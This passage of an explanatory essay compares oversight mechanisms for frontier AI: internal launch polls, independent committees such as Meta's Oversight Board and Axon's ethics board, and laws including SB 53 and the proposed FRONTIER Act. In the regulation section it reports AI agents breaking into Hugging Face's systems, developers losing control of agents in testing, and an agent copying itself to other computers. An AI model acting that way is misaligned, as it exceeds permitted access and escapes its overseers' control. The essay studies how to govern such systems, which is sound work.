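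Suppose instead that the mandate allows some internal use before the outside review is complete. The team holds a poll, and the head of testing answers "no-go" because the evaluators still need two months, so the team holds off on using the model. The team could then consider a smaller request, in line with Hastings-Woodhouse's view that a model can be safe enough for some purposes and not others. The model might check old experiments for errors inside a sandbox, while people continue to choose new experiments and write the code for its successor. Two people would approve its access, neither of them the engineer who configured it. Its entry in the register would expire in two months, so continuing would require a new decision once the evaluators had reported. Anyone on the team could halt its use sooner.

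This would be a better answer than starting at once or leaving the model idle, and people who know the system are well placed to find it. But the executives who wrote the mandate may badly want the research to begin. Unless someone outside the team can stop them, they could amend the mandate that afternoon or reassign the head of testing before the next poll.

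## The case for an oversight committee that reports publicly

An executive who can quickly and quietly rewrite a team's mandate would think harder about doing so if an oversight committee were going to publish its conclusions about the change.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that footballers do not call their own fouls, however good they are. Engineers who have spent a year on a model want it to work, and their shares may gain value if it does. A reviewer with no such interest can ask why the team dropped a particular test, and the team then has to give a reason, which may well be a good one.

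Even an independent committee needs someone to check its work, and publishing its reasons makes this easier. Scientists, journalists and other companies can then judge the committee as well as the company, and the public record will show if it approves everything.

Committee members can also give the public early warning. Axon, an American company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, used to show products it was only considering to its AI ethics board. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), nine members wrote that this had let them inform legislators, activists, police agencies and Axon's competitors.

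A company can set up a committee without waiting for a law, and the committee can oversee the product across borders, which a national regulator would struggle to do. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what the company removes from Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has ruled on posts about politics in Iran, Haiti and Mexico.

### Three grades of committee

Committees differ most in what happens when the company disagrees with them.

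An advisory committee can only recommend. The company usually appoints the members, decides whether to pay them and what to show them, and can dissolve the committee at any time. Members can publish only what their terms allow, so an unhappy member bound by a strict confidentiality agreement may have no option but to resign. Most AI laboratories give outsiders no more power than this. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, outsiders can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

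A stronger committee can require the company to reply publicly to each recommendation, even those it refuses to follow. Members of such a committee need fixed terms and funding that the company cannot withdraw, since it could otherwise end an awkward exchange by dissolving the committee. They also need the right to request documents, or the company can base its replies on facts that only it has seen.

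A committee with the power to block the company's actions has to see each proposal before the company acts, and it should publish its approvals as well as its refusals. The company should not be able to choose all the members or dissolve the committee on its own, so a contract, a charter or a law has to protect it. Few bodies have this power over an AI developer, though OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and Anthropic's trust have some of it.

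A committee can have the power to block AI deployments without being independent. TechTarget's *Does your organization need an AI ethics committee?* describes a committee at BlackLine, an accounting software company, that can halt the company's AI deployments. Its members work in departments such as product, legal and security, so they are reviewing their own colleagues' work.

### DeepMind Health's reviewers

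DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, founded a health division in February 2016. Its first product was Streams, an app that alerts hospital staff to signs of sudden kidney damage. DeepMind also recruited nine unpaid reviewers to scrutinise the division.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reported that its members signed no non-disclosure agreements and chose their own outside experts, and that DeepMind paid the bills. The company's only condition was that they publish an annual report. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society urged other companies working with sensitive data to do the same.

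For their first report, in July 2017, the reviewers commissioned a legal opinion and a security audit. The day before the report came out, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free, a group of London hospitals, had broken data protection law by giving DeepMind patient details to test Streams. The reviewers asked DeepMind to publish future contracts with public bodies almost in full and to plan properly how it would consult patients.

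By the reviewers' second report, in June 2018, DeepMind had put its contracts with two more hospital trusts on its website and dealt with some minor security flaws. Consultation had improved most, but the reviewers still found no coherent plan for following it up.

The reviewers also raised the harder problem that Alphabet, Google's parent company, might order DeepMind Health to break its promises. They recommended finding ways to make those promises survive a new chief executive or a decision by the owners. Five months later, on 13 November, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. The move also ended the panel, Research Professional News reported. DeepMind said that a panel focused on Britain was unlikely to suit an international business, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

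The panel had always depended on DeepMind's goodwill. By 2018 its members had agreed to give the company five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. DeepMind's head of applied AI had the final say on new appointments. The members had proposed a fee of £6,157 a year for each reviewer because the workload was growing. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* relayed a report that some members had questioned their access to information and the weight of their recommendations.

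### Google's council and Axon's board

In 2019 Google launched an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and cancelled it about a week later. Critics had objected to some members' past statements and positions, according to Techzine's *Google also disbanded AI watchdog focused on health care*. The council closed before it could advise on anything or use its powers, because too few people accepted Google's choice of members.

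Axon's board lasted longer and had some influence. The Markup's *Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes it as a dozen academics, lawyers, activists and former law enforcement officials. The Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* reports that in 2019 Axon followed the board's advice and announced that it would not put facial recognition on its body cameras. The company also withdrew a tool for collecting social media data after the board objected.

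In May 2022 the board voted 8–4 against a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would have used them only where an officer might otherwise have fired a gun. The members knew that Axon could ignore the vote, so they also set out the controls that a responsible trial would need.

Later that month a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon announced that it would develop the drones for schools and other public places, along with real-time surveillance cameras. The board had never considered this use. Fortune (2022) noted that Axon's chief executive had promoted drones in schools since at least 2019, which gave the company plenty of time to consult the board.

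Nine of the 12 members announced their resignations on 6 June, and Axon halted the project. The chief executive had defended the announcement as part of a public conversation about school safety, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. The public row stopped the company within days, after a private vote had failed to do so. The resignations probably helped, but nobody can tell how much, because the plan had alarmed many other people too.

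The victory was also incomplete. The public did not learn the board's reasons for the May vote until the former members published them in a later report for the Policing Project, where they also said Axon was still pushing for armed drones. The Markup reported that Axon later bought a maker of military drones. After resigning, the nine members could no longer see what the company was planning.

### Meta's Oversight Board

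Meta, then called Facebook, announced its Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in October 2020. When a user appeals, the Board decides whether a post stays up, and Meta must obey. The Board can also recommend broader changes to Meta's rules, which Meta may refuse but must answer publicly.

*From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Oversight Board's review of its first five years, describes the Board's safeguards. Members serve fixed terms, and Meta funds the Board through an irrevocable trust, so the company cannot withdraw money already committed if it dislikes a ruling. The Board also admits that it never gets as much access or influence as it would like.

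The Board used both powers in a June 2026 case. A user had reported a sexualised AI video that impersonated a friend, and Meta left it up. The Board ordered Meta to remove the video. It also recommended that Meta let people choose trusted friends who could report such images for them. Meta has to answer that recommendation but need not adopt it (Engadget, *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more*). The Board still takes cases regularly, and the 2026 numbering in its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* has passed 50.

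How often Meta follows the recommendations depends on what counts as following them. According to the five-year review, Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives a nearly identical figure, 74% of 317, but includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta says it was already carrying out. Writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, Turner (2026) reported that the company had responded to 326 by the end of 2025, though a response can be a refusal.

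An appendix Meta published for the second half of 2025 is more informative. It lists 89 recommendations, of which Meta had completed 21. Another 49 were in progress, 17 were long-term work, and Meta planned no further updates on two. Many of those in progress may still succeed, but it is too early to call them "implemented".

Some changes had effects that the Board could measure. Meta had treated an Iranian protest slogan, roughly "down with Khamenei", as a threat of violence. After the Board persuaded the company to allow it, Instagram posts containing the slogan rose 29% across the same pages, groups and accounts.

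The Board had much less influence over the changes that Zuckerberg announced in January 2025, which did not need its consent. Meta would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States and rely on Community Notes, a system in which users add context to one another's posts. It also relaxed some rules on hateful speech. The Star's *Meta's oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) reported that the Board criticised the overhaul in April and made 17 recommendations.

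In November 2025 Meta asked its Oversight Board for advice on taking Community Notes to other countries. The Board replied in March 2026 with a list of places where Meta should delay or avoid a launch, including repressive states and countries close to a major election. It did not tell Meta to halt the expansion, according to *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout* (Jahangir, 2026).

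In October 2026 Meta removed accounts belonging to the No Kings movement, which opposes some of President Trump's policies, just before nationwide protests. The company apologised and blamed an automated error. The Oversight Board replied that it had repeatedly warned of such failures during elections, and that it was "unclear" why Meta had not resolved the problem much faster, according to The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026). After nearly six years of rulings, the Board still did not have enough information about the company's workings to explain the delay.

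### What publication does to a committee

People may speak differently when they expect the public to read what they say. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, told Congress in 1993 that publishing its policy discussions would reduce them to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". An accident soon allowed researchers to test his prediction.

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, most of them learned that typed transcripts had survived. Under pressure from Congress, the Federal Reserve agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed that transcripts of future meetings would be published too.

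Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used this surprise as a natural experiment in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*. They ran the transcripts of 149 meetings between 1987 and 2006 through a program that sorts words into topics. They then took a period of about eight years spanning the discovery and compared what the 19 people on the committee in late 1993 said before and after it.

At each meeting, members first gave their views of the economy, which they had spent weeks preparing, and later debated interest rates, with Greenspan stating his preference first. After the discovery, members used 53% more numbers when discussing the economy. In the debate they spoke 30% more words but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. They seem to have been reading out longer scripts and arguing less.

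But the economy was also changing in those years, which could have changed the conversation. The researchers therefore compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newcomers have more of a reputation to win or lose, so publicity should affect them more.

Newcomers changed in two ways. When discussing the economy, they brought in a wider range of topics and many more numbers. For each year less of experience, a member's use of numbers rose by an extra 0.21 per meeting. A member with 20 fewer years at the Federal Reserve than a colleague therefore had an increase about four numbers larger, or half the earlier average of eight. In the debate on interest rates, newcomers became more timid. Relative to the veterans, their questions fell by about half of the earlier average and their statements by a third. They kept closer to their colleagues' topics and became slightly less likely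 to disagree with Greenspan.

Publicity therefore made members both better prepared and more conformist. To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the topics a member raised later appeared in others' remarks. By this measure, newcomers gained influence, including over Greenspan, and the researchers concluded that the benefit of preparation was at least as large as the harm from conformity. When they repeated the main analysis with a made-up discovery date in 1990, they found almost no effect, which makes coincidence less likely. However, members can influence topics without having good judgement, and the researchers did not test whether the committee set interest rates any better.

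Conformity would be especially harmful in a committee overseeing AI, because its most valuable member may be the only one who objects. Such a committee could ask members to write down their assessments before the chair speaks, and publish those assessments with its decision. It could withhold the transcript of the debate for several years so that members feel freer to think aloud.

### When reporting changed a decision

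Zahra Timsah, whose company sells tools for governing AI, told TechTarget that a committee unable to influence or stop a deployment is "ethics theater". Google's council never began its work. The other three committees could not block a product, but they did have influence. DeepMind published contracts, Axon left facial recognition out of its cameras, and Meta changed its rules.

None of the three committees prevailed when a company's leaders had already decided on a larger change. The reviewers could not protect DeepMind Health's independence from Google. Axon announced its drones for schools despite the vote, and Zuckerberg did not need the Board's agreement to drop the fact-checkers. Axon's decision on facial recognition is the best evidence that a committee without a veto can shape an important product.

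In most of the successes, the committee asked the company to do something specific, such as post a contract on a website, so anyone could see whether it had complied. The committee also checked afterward. DeepMind's reviewers returned after a year, and the Oversight Board (2026) requires proof from Meta before it counts a recommendation as implemented. Early consultation helped too. Axon's committee members could give useful advice on products they saw early, but could only protest against a plan that the company announced without consulting them.

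DeepMind also had to care what the report's readers thought, because it needed the trust of hospitals and patients, who had just learned that the Royal Free had broken the law in its handling of patient data. An AI developer whose investors want a faster launch might ignore an equally critical report.

This evidence is thin. It covers only a handful of committees, and much of it comes from the committees and companies themselves, which like to report that their work together made a difference.

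### A vote on the unreviewed model

Suppose the executives at the invented company tell a committee of outsiders on Monday that they want the new model to start AI research immediately, two months before the evaluators finish.

An advisory committee can urge the company to delay the model's research, but the company can start it anyway. Members working under the DeepMind panel's later terms would have to give five working days' notice before publishing a warning, so the model could do a week of research before anyone outside the company heard about it.

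A committee that can demand an answer would make the executives publish their reasons for not waiting. One of them would have to sign a statement admitting that nobody outside the company has yet established whether the model is safe to rely on. That might embarrass them into changing the decision, particularly if customers or a government were paying attention. The company could reasonably ask to keep technical details out of the statement, since its competitor would read it.

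If the committee had the power to block requests, it could delay the research or allow only a smaller job, such as checking old experiments for errors. It would need to meet within a day or two, because slow approval of a harmless request also does damage. The executives have a serious objection. If the committee refuses and the competitor pulls ahead, the company bears the loss, not the members. Critics will also blame the members more readily for approving a disaster than for delaying a benefit, so the members may refuse too often. Publishing the reasons for a refusal could help outsiders spot excessive caution, but the company would still have lost two months.

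Executives determined to go ahead could bypass the committee by moving the model to a part of the business outside its remit. DeepMind Health's review panel came to an end in a similar way when the Streams team moved to Google. The committee's founding contract could forbid such a move, but someone other than the company would need the right to enforce it.

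## The case for government regulation

A company can dissolve an oversight committee or move a model outside the committee's remit, but it cannot repeal a law or exempt a model from it. A law also binds the company's competitors. That matters because executives who want to start early often argue that somebody else will start if they wait.

According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the people who run the AI laboratories said publicly in September 2026 that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. A company that holds back a model may lose years of work to a rival that doesn't, and the world may be no safer. If the same rule stops both companies, neither falls behind the other.

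Public authorities can also compel disclosures and changes that a committee can only request. An attorney general can subpoena internal messages, and a court can fine a company or order it to change its practices. The officials who use these powers answer to voters, directly or through politicians, and voters seem to care about AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than half of voters in a November 2026 NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

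Under the strictest version of this case, a company has no vote on whether its own work stops, just as a restaurant owner has no vote on whether a health inspector closes the kitchen. Like the owner, the company may still present evidence, explain what a halt would cost and appeal afterwards. An AI company's shareholders gain from a launch, while people who own no shares bear much of the risk. Regulators have good reason to make the company's engineers testify, since they understand the model better than any official does, but that expertise is a weak reason to let their employer decide.

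### Four instruments

Disclosure duties require companies to publish their safety policies and test results and to report accidents. These duties are cheap and do not require the regulator to judge whether a model is safe, but they do not stop a company from continuing after it discloses a danger.

Licensing requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, much as an aircraft maker needs a certificate before an airline can fly a new design. The company has to show that the model is safe enough, so doubt about its safety counts against approval. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested a licensing agency for powerful AI when he testified to the US Senate in May 2023. To license models well, the regulator needs tests that distinguish safe models from dangerous ones. If the tests are poor, it may approve a model that should have been stopped and give it the government's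 endorsement. If a licence were required only for release, the company could also still use an unlicensed model internally.

Resident supervision comes from banking. American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, where they read internal reports and question managers throughout the year. An examiner inside an AI company might hear about a risky plan before anyone carried it out. But examiners who spend years at one company may come to share their colleagues' views, which is one reason bank regulators rotate them.

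Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. In these markets, the government sets the results it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private firms to supervise AI companies. Each AI company must hire one of these firms. The firms can pay for scarce experts and compete to invent better tests. They could also compete by being lenient, so the government has to check their work and withdraw licences from those that are too lax.

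### What the law requires in December 2026

Current laws rely mainly on disclosure. None of the three below requires a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model.

| | EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Companies that put such models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million | Developers above the same computing and revenue thresholds |
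| Main reports | Technical documents, a public summary of training data and, for systemic-risk models, serious incidents | A safety framework, a report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, and critical incidents within 15 days (24 hours if lives are in imminent danger) | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Enforcer | European Commission, through its AI Office | State attorney general | State attorney general; a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives reports |
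| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Timing | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European rules are by far the strongest. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of €1.5 billion. The European Commission can test a model itself and order the company to restrict or withdraw it.

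SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, so breaking a promise can become an offence. But the companies write the promises, and a cautious lawyer might advise them to promise less. The law also defines reportable accidents narrowly, counting a loss of control over a model only if somebody is killed or injured. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without physically hurting anyone.

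### Two federal proposals

By the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no comparable law. The main proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House in July after months of negotiation. The Institute for Law & AI says that Obernolte had struggled to find a Democrat who would support overriding state laws, and that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model helped persuade Trahan.

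In October, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing lawmakers its own draft AI safety bill. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft's threshold for blocking a model is a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same figures. The two proposals differ more on who checks the companies, who can stop them and what happens to state law.

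The FRONTIER Act would create a form of regulatory market. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the organisation could see unredacted records at any time. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the Under Secretary to revoke the licence if models that the organisation has verified turn out to carry unacceptable risk. The organisation can keep its licence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy but the developer had failed to act, which gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing.

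Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. Both proposals would let companies pay their own evaluators, although Anthropic's draft forbids tying the payment to the result. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers licensing the bare minimum. Without it, he expects evaluators to compete by offering the least troublesome audit at the lowest price. thezvi quotes him alongside harsher critics in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock also praised parts of the draft, including its better rules on what evaluators can see.

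Under either proposal, an evaluator who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The FRONTIER Act would then let the Secretary of Commerce directly suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on fresh findings. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Ignoring an order could cost the developer $10 million per violation per day.

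Anthropic's draft bill would have the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to order a halt to a dangerous AI model. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that no other department or official could halt a model independently. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, defended the courts' role, saying such substantial power needs protection from abuse. He accepted that the standard of proof must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi answers that frontier AI can cause permanent harm, so the government should be able to take a model down first and argue later.

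The disagreement is about whether to fear a dangerous model more than a president who misuses the power to stop it. Bullock thinks Anthropic's draft is weaker, but concedes that someone who distrusts the executive could reasonably prefer it. A judge offers some protection against a political vendetta. But the judge would depend on the same technical evidence as the Secretary, and an AI agent that is copying itself to other computers would keep doing so while the court arranged a hearing.

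Both proposals would override some state law. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Anthropic's draft covers the same subjects. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted by thezvi, reads it as also preventing states from suspending a model to protect their citizens. Cimino said Anthropic would revise the wording and wanted states to keep a role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model.

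Trahan has since moved towards preserving stricter state laws. Her outline of 19 November would make the federal rules a minimum that states could exceed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte has not agreed to her changes. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers both the scope and the timing of any law uncertain in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

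Another flaw in the FRONTIER Act, less noticed than its override of state law, is that the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a dangerous model could fall below the computing threshold, and only Congress could bring it back under the law.

### California takes OpenAI to court

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in and other incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the complaint. About 700 agents allegedly took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which lasted roughly two and a half days. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

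The two claims rest on general laws rather than SB 53, perhaps partly because SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. One claim is that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading people about its safety. The other is that its testing created a public nuisance, a concept courts more often apply to things such as pollution. Because both claims depend on general laws, the wording of a federal override matters a great deal. The FRONTIER Act would preserve such laws, while Calvin fears that Anthropic's draft would take away some of the state courts' general power to order a company to stop.

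Bonta's office argues in *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the suit also accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations. OpenAI's spokesman disputed this account in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), telling the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. He added that the state had singled out OpenAI for a problem every major laboratory had found. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

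California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be $200,000 per defendant, a very small sum for OpenAI. The state's other demands could affect the company much more. California wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and a judge to order changes to how the company works.

The suit also tests whether a government will act against an industry it needs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but he did so four months after the attack, and he is asking a court to fix practices that no official had a duty to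 inspect beforehand.

### Boeing and Credit Suisse

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets employees of aircraft makers do much of the work of certifying new designs. The manufacturer pays them, but they act for the regulator. At Boeing, this arrangement failed to catch a fatal flaw in the 737 MAX. A single faulty sensor could cause flight software called MCAS to force the nose down. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

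A House of Representatives committee investigated, and its final report of September 2020 described how the flaw got through certification. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents perceived undue pressure in this role.

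This is regulatory capture, though it required no bribery. The FAA lacked the staff and expertise to do all the work itself, so it relied on people whose careers depended on Boeing.

The FAA also hesitated to use a power it undoubtedly had. After the first crash, its analysts estimated that without a fix to MCAS, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft fly while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came about three months later.

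Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, carried out 108 on-site inspections of Credit Suisse between 2018 and 2022, according to its own review of the bank's collapse, published in December 2023. It made 382 demands for improvement after these inspections and rated the risk as high or critical in 113 of them, but the scandals and losses continued. In March 2023, customers were withdrawing their money so fast that the Swiss government arranged an emergency sale to UBS, the bank's main rival.

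FINMA blamed its limited powers, which are only part of the explanation. It could not fine banks and could rarely publish the results of its proceedings, so the bank's managers could keep most of FINMA's criticism private. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2024 that the bank's leaders were chiefly responsible, but it also criticised FINMA for easing the bank's capital requirements in 2017. FINMA had completed 11 enforcement proceedings against the bank since 2012 and only three against individuals.

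Boeing's case shows the risk of relying on private supervisors. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be safer than Boeing's representatives because they would work for separate firms and could lose their licences, but the developers would still choose and pay them. The Credit Suisse case shows that resident supervision can fail too. An examiner inside an AI company could write hundreds of accurate warnings to no effect if their superiors were unwilling to order a halt.

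Understaffing could make both problems worse. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would have to license and monitor the verifiers. A regulator without enough experts would have to rely heavily on what the verifiers told it, as the FAA relied on what Boeing told it.

### When the regulator is also a customer

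Governments also buy AI, and a government may want a company to remove a safeguard. In July 2025, the US Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The following January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to add a clause allowing "any lawful use" to its AI contracts. Anthropic wanted to keep barring the department from using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

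In a statement on 26 February 2026, Amodei said that the company would not drop the limits. He argued that current models were too unreliable to control weapons without people. By his account, the department had threatened to declare Anthropic a supply chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. He pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic's models were dangerous and the second that they were essential.

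The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. The department argued that the law, not a supplier, should determine how the armed forces operate. This is a respectable argument, since Amodei, unlike the government, was not elected. But designating a company a security risk goes much further than taking the government's business elsewhere, because it can also drive away military contractors.

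Anthropic sued in two courts in March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures before her, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. On 8 April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the Defense Department's control over its wartime suppliers than to the company's financial losses. As a result, Anthropic could work for other agencies that spring but not under Defense Department contracts.

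In June the same government acted as Anthropic's regulator. The White House, worried about cyberattacks, used export-control law to make the company cut off foreign users of its Mythos and Fable 5 models, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. Anthropic cut off all users of the models to make sure it complied. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* dates the shutdown from 12 June to 1 July.

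The order may have had nothing to do with the quarrel over weapons. Mythos had real hacking abilities, and the government had no law designed for such a case, so it used the one available. But Anthropic had just fought the government in court and had reason to wonder whether the two were connected, and outsiders could not easily check. The episode makes Anthropic's preference for a judge easier to understand, although the company also has a commercial interest in being hard to stop.

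The FRONTIER Act would help by requiring written reasons, time limits and reports to Congress. It would do little about the government's own use of AI, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. If a department and a developer agreed on a dangerous but lawful military use, the verifier would have no grounds under the Act to refer it.

### Investor-owned companies under public rules

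The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues against government takeovers of AI companies, though a takeover could let a government avoid bargaining with them. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), he proposes that private companies build AGI, that people and governments worldwide buy shares in them, and that the country where they are based regulates them.

In Bostrom's main example, a single American company sells shares to the public. Foreign governments may buy them too, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. Some shares carry more votes than others, and those with the most votes might go to founders or to citizens of countries that accept a responsible-AI agreement. The US government can block an unsafe product, or stop the company from developing more advanced models until it meets safety standards. In return, the government promises not to seize the company, impose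 punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom also considers a version with several competing companies, which he thinks is close to the present situation.

He prefers this to nationalisation for three main reasons. Property law is old and well tested, whereas a government AGI project would need new institutions just when events were moving fastest. Rival countries that own part of the company have less reason to race against it or sabotage it. And a national project would exclude the 95.8% of humanity who are not American. Americans could also lose democratic control of the project if someone used it to seize power.

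Bostrom roughly quantifies the fairness argument with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and close to 1 when one person has everything. He puts the world's share ownership at about 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and nobody else had any, the figure would be 0.96. By this measure, open investment in a company is slightly less unequal than a national project, and taxes on the company's profits would widen the difference between the two.

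The comparison works better for money than for control. Bostrom's illustration includes founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, which would make power far more concentrated than ownership. Anyone can buy shares in Meta, but Zuckerberg can outvote all the other shareholders combined. If the US government ran a national project, American citizens would have equal votes for that government, however poor they were. Bostrom acknowledges that people in poor countries would have very little influence under his plan, but thinks they would have even less under the realistic alternatives.

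His plan also needs a capable regulator, and he doubts that ordinary rule-making could keep up with rapid progress in AI, comparing it to managing a military campaign by issuing regulations. He proposes that the company and the state work more closely, through regular meetings or government representatives inside the company. That might give officials the information they need in time, but it would also recreate the conditions in which the FAA came to rely on Boeing.

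### A rule for the unreviewed model

In December 2026, neither SB 53 nor any federal statute would specifically require the invented company to wait for its evaluators, but SB 53 would require it to follow its own published framework. If the framework promised an outside review before the model did AI research, the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for starting early, which is little to pay for a two-month lead. European duties apply mainly to models that a company puts on the market, so most of them might not apply to a model used only inside the company.

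The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the research, but only on evidence of imminent catastrophic risk, which the evaluators are still gathering. A provisional order would also expire after 45 days, about two weeks before the evaluators finish. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan's revised version would add audits and disclosure for AI that helps to build new models. These requirements would make the company explain what it was doing, but would not make it wait.

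thezvi reports that eight states suing OpenAI have asked judges to bar the company from creating models that can improve themselves until it can ensure that those models share human values. But such an order would not bind OpenAI's competitors.

A licensing rule would apply to the competitor too. Suppose no developer could use a new frontier model for AI research until outside evaluators had reported. The company would wait two months, but its rival would have to wait as long with its own next model, so neither would fall behind by being careful. The company could apply for a more limited use of the model in the meantime, and the regulator would need enough experts to answer within days.

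The rule would delay harmless models along with dangerous ones, and it would not bind a laboratory in China. It would also need a deadline for the evaluators, or one slow team could hold up useful work for months. If the executives couldn't persuade the regulator to make an exception, they could go to the president, who might want the model for the armed forces and could pressure the officials enforcing the rule.

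## Whether groups make fewer serious mistakes than individuals

Even if nobody at the invented company hides a test result and no president pressures its regulator, the people deciding whether the new model may start AI research could misread the evidence. A launch poll, an oversight committee and a licensing panel each rely on several people's judgement instead of a single leader's, and their defenders usually assume that this leads to fewer mistakes. Mathematicians have worked out when that should be true, and economists have looked for the effect in students, companies and countries.

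### Condorcet's jury theorem

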